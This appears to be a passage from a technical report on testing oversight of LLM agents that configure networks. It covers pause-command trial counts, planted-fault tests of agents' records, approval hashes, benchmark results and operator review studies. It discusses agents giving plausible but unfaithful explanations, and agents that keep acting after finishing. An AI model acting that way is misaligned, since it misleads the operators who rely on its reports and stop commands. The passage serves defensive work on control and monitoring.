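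### Why the pause needs 3,000 trials

The 3/n rule for widening an agent's permissions applies to pauses too, and comes from the following calculation. If a pause fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, the company needs a run of successes so long that a product with a failure rate of 0.1% would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

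0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

That means 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 3,000.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

A supplier that demonstrates 30 successful pauses has therefore shown only that fewer than about one in ten will fail. If each trial takes a minute, 3,000 trials take 50 hours on one test network, or five hours on ten in parallel.

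A supplier can fail this test even if its product meets the requirement. A product that fails 0.05% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. With a failure rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. The company could instead allow one failure in about 4,740 trials, which supports the same claim. It has to choose the rule before testing starts, because a supplier that restarts the count after every failure will eventually get a clean run.

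The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which operators will use the command. If the company divides 3,000 trials equally among six conditions, such as a hung model, a congested link and a restarting router, each condition gets 500. If none of those 500 fails, they show only that the failure rate in that condition is below about 0.6%. If the company cares most about pauses during congestion, it should run most of the trials under congestion. It also has to repeat the test after any update to the enforcement point, though a new LLM alone should make little difference.

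### Testing records with planted faults

A testable version of OBS-7, which covers tracing alarms to their causes, might read: "When an agent's change causes an alarm, the supervisory plane MUST supply records that let a trained engineer identify the change and the faulty step behind it within 20 minutes." The system could pass if engineers succeed on at least 54 of 60 planted faults.

For each fault, a test team changes one thing on an emulated network. It might give the agent an old capacity table, make a tool report the wrong load for one link, or have a second agent take R9 out of service. The engineers receive only the alarm and the records. About ten more alarms should have causes unrelated to any agent, such as a sudden rise in traffic, so that an engineer who always blames the agent doesn't do well.

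A result of 54 out of 60 is 90%, and the true rate probably lies between about 80% and 95%. That range assumes the results are independent, but engineers learn from earlier trials. Someone who has found one outdated table will check for another first the next time, so the team should use several engineers and vary the order of the faults.

A second group should get the same alarms with only the routers' own logs. If that group traces 40 faults, the agent's records account for 14 of the 54. The faults that engineers fail to trace are also useful. If engineers repeatedly find the right retrieval step but can't tell which version of the table the agent read, the record lacks a field for it. If the record included the version but nobody opened it, the display or the engineers' training needs to be improved.

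### What a test of explanations can show

Only part of OBS-2, the requirement on evidence and reasoning, can be tested as pass or fail. That part might read: "When an agent proposes a high-risk change, the tool layer MUST record the identifier, version and time of every source it returned to the agent. The supervisory plane MUST store what an engineer needs to repeat the digital twin's trials of the plan and of at least one alternative."

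| Claim | Test | Can a product pass or fail today? |
|---|---|---|
| The record includes all the evidence | Supply 100 known documents and tool results, and look for each in the record | Yes |
| An engineer can trace each source | Open every source by its identifier and version, and compare its contents with the original | Yes |
| An engineer can reproduce the alternative | Repeat the trial of R4 from the stored data and get 34 ms again, to within 1 ms | Yes |
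| The agent's stated reasoning is the true cause of its choice | None that settles a single decision | No |

OBS-2 also calls for traceability of how outside information "influenced the agent's reasoning steps", which is similar to the last row. Running the agent repeatedly with and without a document shows only the document's average influence, not why the agent chose R9 on a particular night.

One proposed measure looks like a solution. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Evaluate LLM Agents for Network Configuration*, an Internet-Draft that expired in July 2026, give each agent a "reasoning score". Software converts the agent's reasoning and an expert's into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and calculates the cosine similarity:

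S = (a · g) / (‖a‖ ‖g‖)

The agent's embedding is a, and the expert's is g. If a were (3, 4) and g were (4, 3), the score would be 24/25, or 0.96.

The score measures how similar the agent's text is to the expert's. Suppose the expert wrote "R9 has the most spare capacity". An agent that copied R9 from an old document and then wrote that sentence would score close to 1, while an agent that reported copying it would score lower. If an agent works in several steps, another LLM first summarises its reasoning, so the score also depends on the quality of that summary. The measure may help researchers find agents that misunderstand a task, but requiring a high score would reward unfaithful explanations that sound right.

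If the requirements left out faithfulness, suppliers would have no reason to improve it. A standard could require them to run the agent with and without a misleading document, then publish how much the document changed the agent's choices and how many explanations mentioned it, along with the other results. Buyers could compare these figures, and nobody would have to claim that a particular score proves an explanation true.

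### Fields for three messages

All these tests depend on messages that different products can read. Three types are enough for a first version: an action proposal, an approval and an intervention report. They need at least the following fields.

| Purpose | Action proposal | Approval | Intervention report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the job | Plan number and version, agent and its owner | Plan number and version, hash of the plan | Command number, plan number, agent |
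| Identify the person | Who made the request, and its exact words | Approver and role | Who ordered the intervention |
| Describe the action | Every setting, with its old and new values | Decision, with any limit it overrides | Type of intervention, such as a pause |
| Support it | Sources with versions and times, trial results | Reason, or the evidence still missing | State of the agent and the network before and after |
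| Define its effect | Affected resources, risk rating and who calculated it | Conditions, such as a check after six links | Completed, partially completed, failed or unknown, with the reason for a failure |
| Set the time | Start, end and time needed to undo the change | Time of the decision and when it expires | Times of receipt, acceptance and effect |

The results in the intervention report come from INT-1. "Unknown" must be a permitted value, because a product that has lost contact with the agent would otherwise have to report a result it cannot confirm.

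The hash ties an approval to one exact plan. If the agent changes a metric from 1,000 to 1,001 after two operators have approved the plan, the hash no longer matches and the enforcement point can reject the write. An engineer can test this by changing one digit in an approved plan.

YANG lets a model's author mark fields as mandatory, and these fields should be marked that way. The standard also needs a rule for fields that a receiver doesn't recognise. Ignoring them is usually harmless, but an older product that ignored the condition "check after six links" would treat a limited approval as a full one. It should reject the whole approval instead.

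The table leaves out the agent's stated reasoning and confidence score, which an operator can look up in the trajectory record by plan number. If they were mandatory in the proposal, suppliers would have to fill in the fields, but nobody could test whether the contents were true.

### Benchmarks that could host the tests

Researchers have built several emulated networks for testing agents, and companies could adapt them instead of starting from nothing.

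*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on configuring networks of several emulated routers that ran real manufacturers' software. An agent could read and change configurations, run diagnostic commands, wait or submit its work, with at most 20 turns per task. Hidden test cases then checked how the network behaved. The researchers made 480 tasks from 96 templates and ran each task on four LLMs, with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 3,840 recorded runs.

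Agents performed best using DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning, passing an average of 96.1% of a task's test cases but fully completing only 85.2% of the tasks. The completion rate is more useful to a network company, because a router with only 11 of its 12 links drained is not ready for an upgrade. The same agents scored only 0.796 when software compared their configuration changes with a reference solution, because different commands can produce the same behaviour. A conformance test should therefore check the network's behaviour rather than look for particular commands.

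Extended reasoning reduced the share of completed tasks from 85.2% to 73.8%. In 7.9% of the runs with reasoning, the agent submitted its work without trying to configure anything. Liu and colleagues read those runs and found that the model had sometimes sent several actions at once, received an error message and stopped. Changing one setting can therefore make earlier test results unreliable, so a test report has to include the settings as well as the name of the LLM.

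The results without extended reasoning also show why operators need a stop command even for agents that are doing well. In about 12% of those runs, the network was correct at the end, but the agent never submitted its work and kept going until it ran out of turns. On a live network, each extra turn is another chance to break something.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass every test case and still cause side effects, such as sending routes where they don't belong, because the tests cover unwanted behaviour only where the task explicitly forbids it. A company could catch more of these side effects by comparing routes and reachability across the whole network before and after each run, and having an engineer explain every difference.

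NIKA, a benchmark of 640 incidents based on 54 kinds of fault, is better suited to planted faults. Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* and tested three LLMs on 150 of the incidents.

| LLM | Detected a fault | Located it | Found the root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
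| GPT-OSS:20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

These are 2025 models, and current ones probably do better. The order of difficulty may well stay the same, since a dropped connection is often easier to see than its cause. Locating faults also became harder as the emulated networks grew from an average of 11 devices to 101, so a good result on a small test network may not carry over to a national one.

NIKA logs every tool call and stores a snapshot of the network's true state at that moment. A team testing OBS-7 could alter what a tool returns, give engineers the agent's records and check their answers against the snapshots. NIKA does not yet evaluate repairs, because Wang and colleagues would first need a way to judge whether a proposed repair is safe. They also note that emulators can't faithfully reproduce problems that appear only at high speeds or on special hardware. A company should therefore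 run most of its 3,000 pauses in an emulator but repeat some on a real router to check the timing.

Two newer benchmarks could contribute other parts. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) has 200 scenarios on eight network layouts in which agents work from unreliable trouble tickets. These scenarios would help with alarms with misleading descriptions. *NetAgentBench* (2026) models configuration work as a finite state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. Engineers could use those states to order a pause at the same point in every trial.

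Suppliers might tune their agents to public tasks. Liu and colleagues vary the addresses, interfaces and protocol settings in each template to make memorised answers less useful. NetPress, a benchmark described in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), generates its scenarios as it runs. A company should still have some secret tasks of its own.

### Tests with operators

None of this shows whether operators can judge a plan from the information they receive. To find out, a company has to test its own staff on good and bad plans, and this too takes many reviews. Suppose operators catch 75% of bad plans with the old approval screen and 90% with a new one. The company would need about 100 reviews of bad plans with each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

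| Share of plans that are bad | Reviews per screen | Time at 4 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 200 | 13 hours |
| 1 in 5 | 500 | 33 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 2,000 | 133 hours |

A test with more bad plans needs fewer reviews but is less realistic, because operators are probably more alert when bad plans are common. Making one plan in five bad is a reasonable compromise, but the result should not be taken as the detection rate in daily work. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so 100 reviews by five operators are weaker evidence than 100 by twenty. The company also has to count the good plans that operators reject, because otherwise a screen that made operators so wary that they rejected every plan would get a perfect score.

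A test like this belongs in the company's own acceptance tests rather than in a conformance test for the supplier's product alone, because the result also depends on the operators' training and workload. A standard could define how to run the test and what to report, so that companies can compare results.

### Interfaces, not models

The tests that give a clear pass or fail all concern interfaces: whether a write reaches the router, whether a source appears in the record, and whether an approval matches a plan. These tests work with any LLM. Wu and colleagues likewise exclude the LLM's architecture, training and planning methods from ICON.

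An agent can comply with every interface and still be bad at its job. Its proposal for R7 could have all the mandatory fields, correct versions and a valid hash, and still send 300 Gbit/s to a router with room for only 165 Gbit/s. Interface tests can't prevent this, so a company also needs benchmarks, and a standard can help make their results comparable. The IESG accepts key words such as MUST for the minimum parts of a benchmarking framework, so the standard could say that a supplier MUST report the LLM's version and settings, the number of trials and every failed run.

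Thresholds are harder to specify. Stopping within two seconds may be fast enough for an agent that changes one link every five seconds, but far too slow for one that rewrites firewall rules many times a second. If the standard set a single limit, it would probably be one that the slowest large supplier could meet. The standard should therefore define how to measure the time to stop and require suppliers to publish the result, and each company should set the limit in its contracts. A product that takes 35 seconds to stop could still conform, but a company would know the figure before using the product on a core router.
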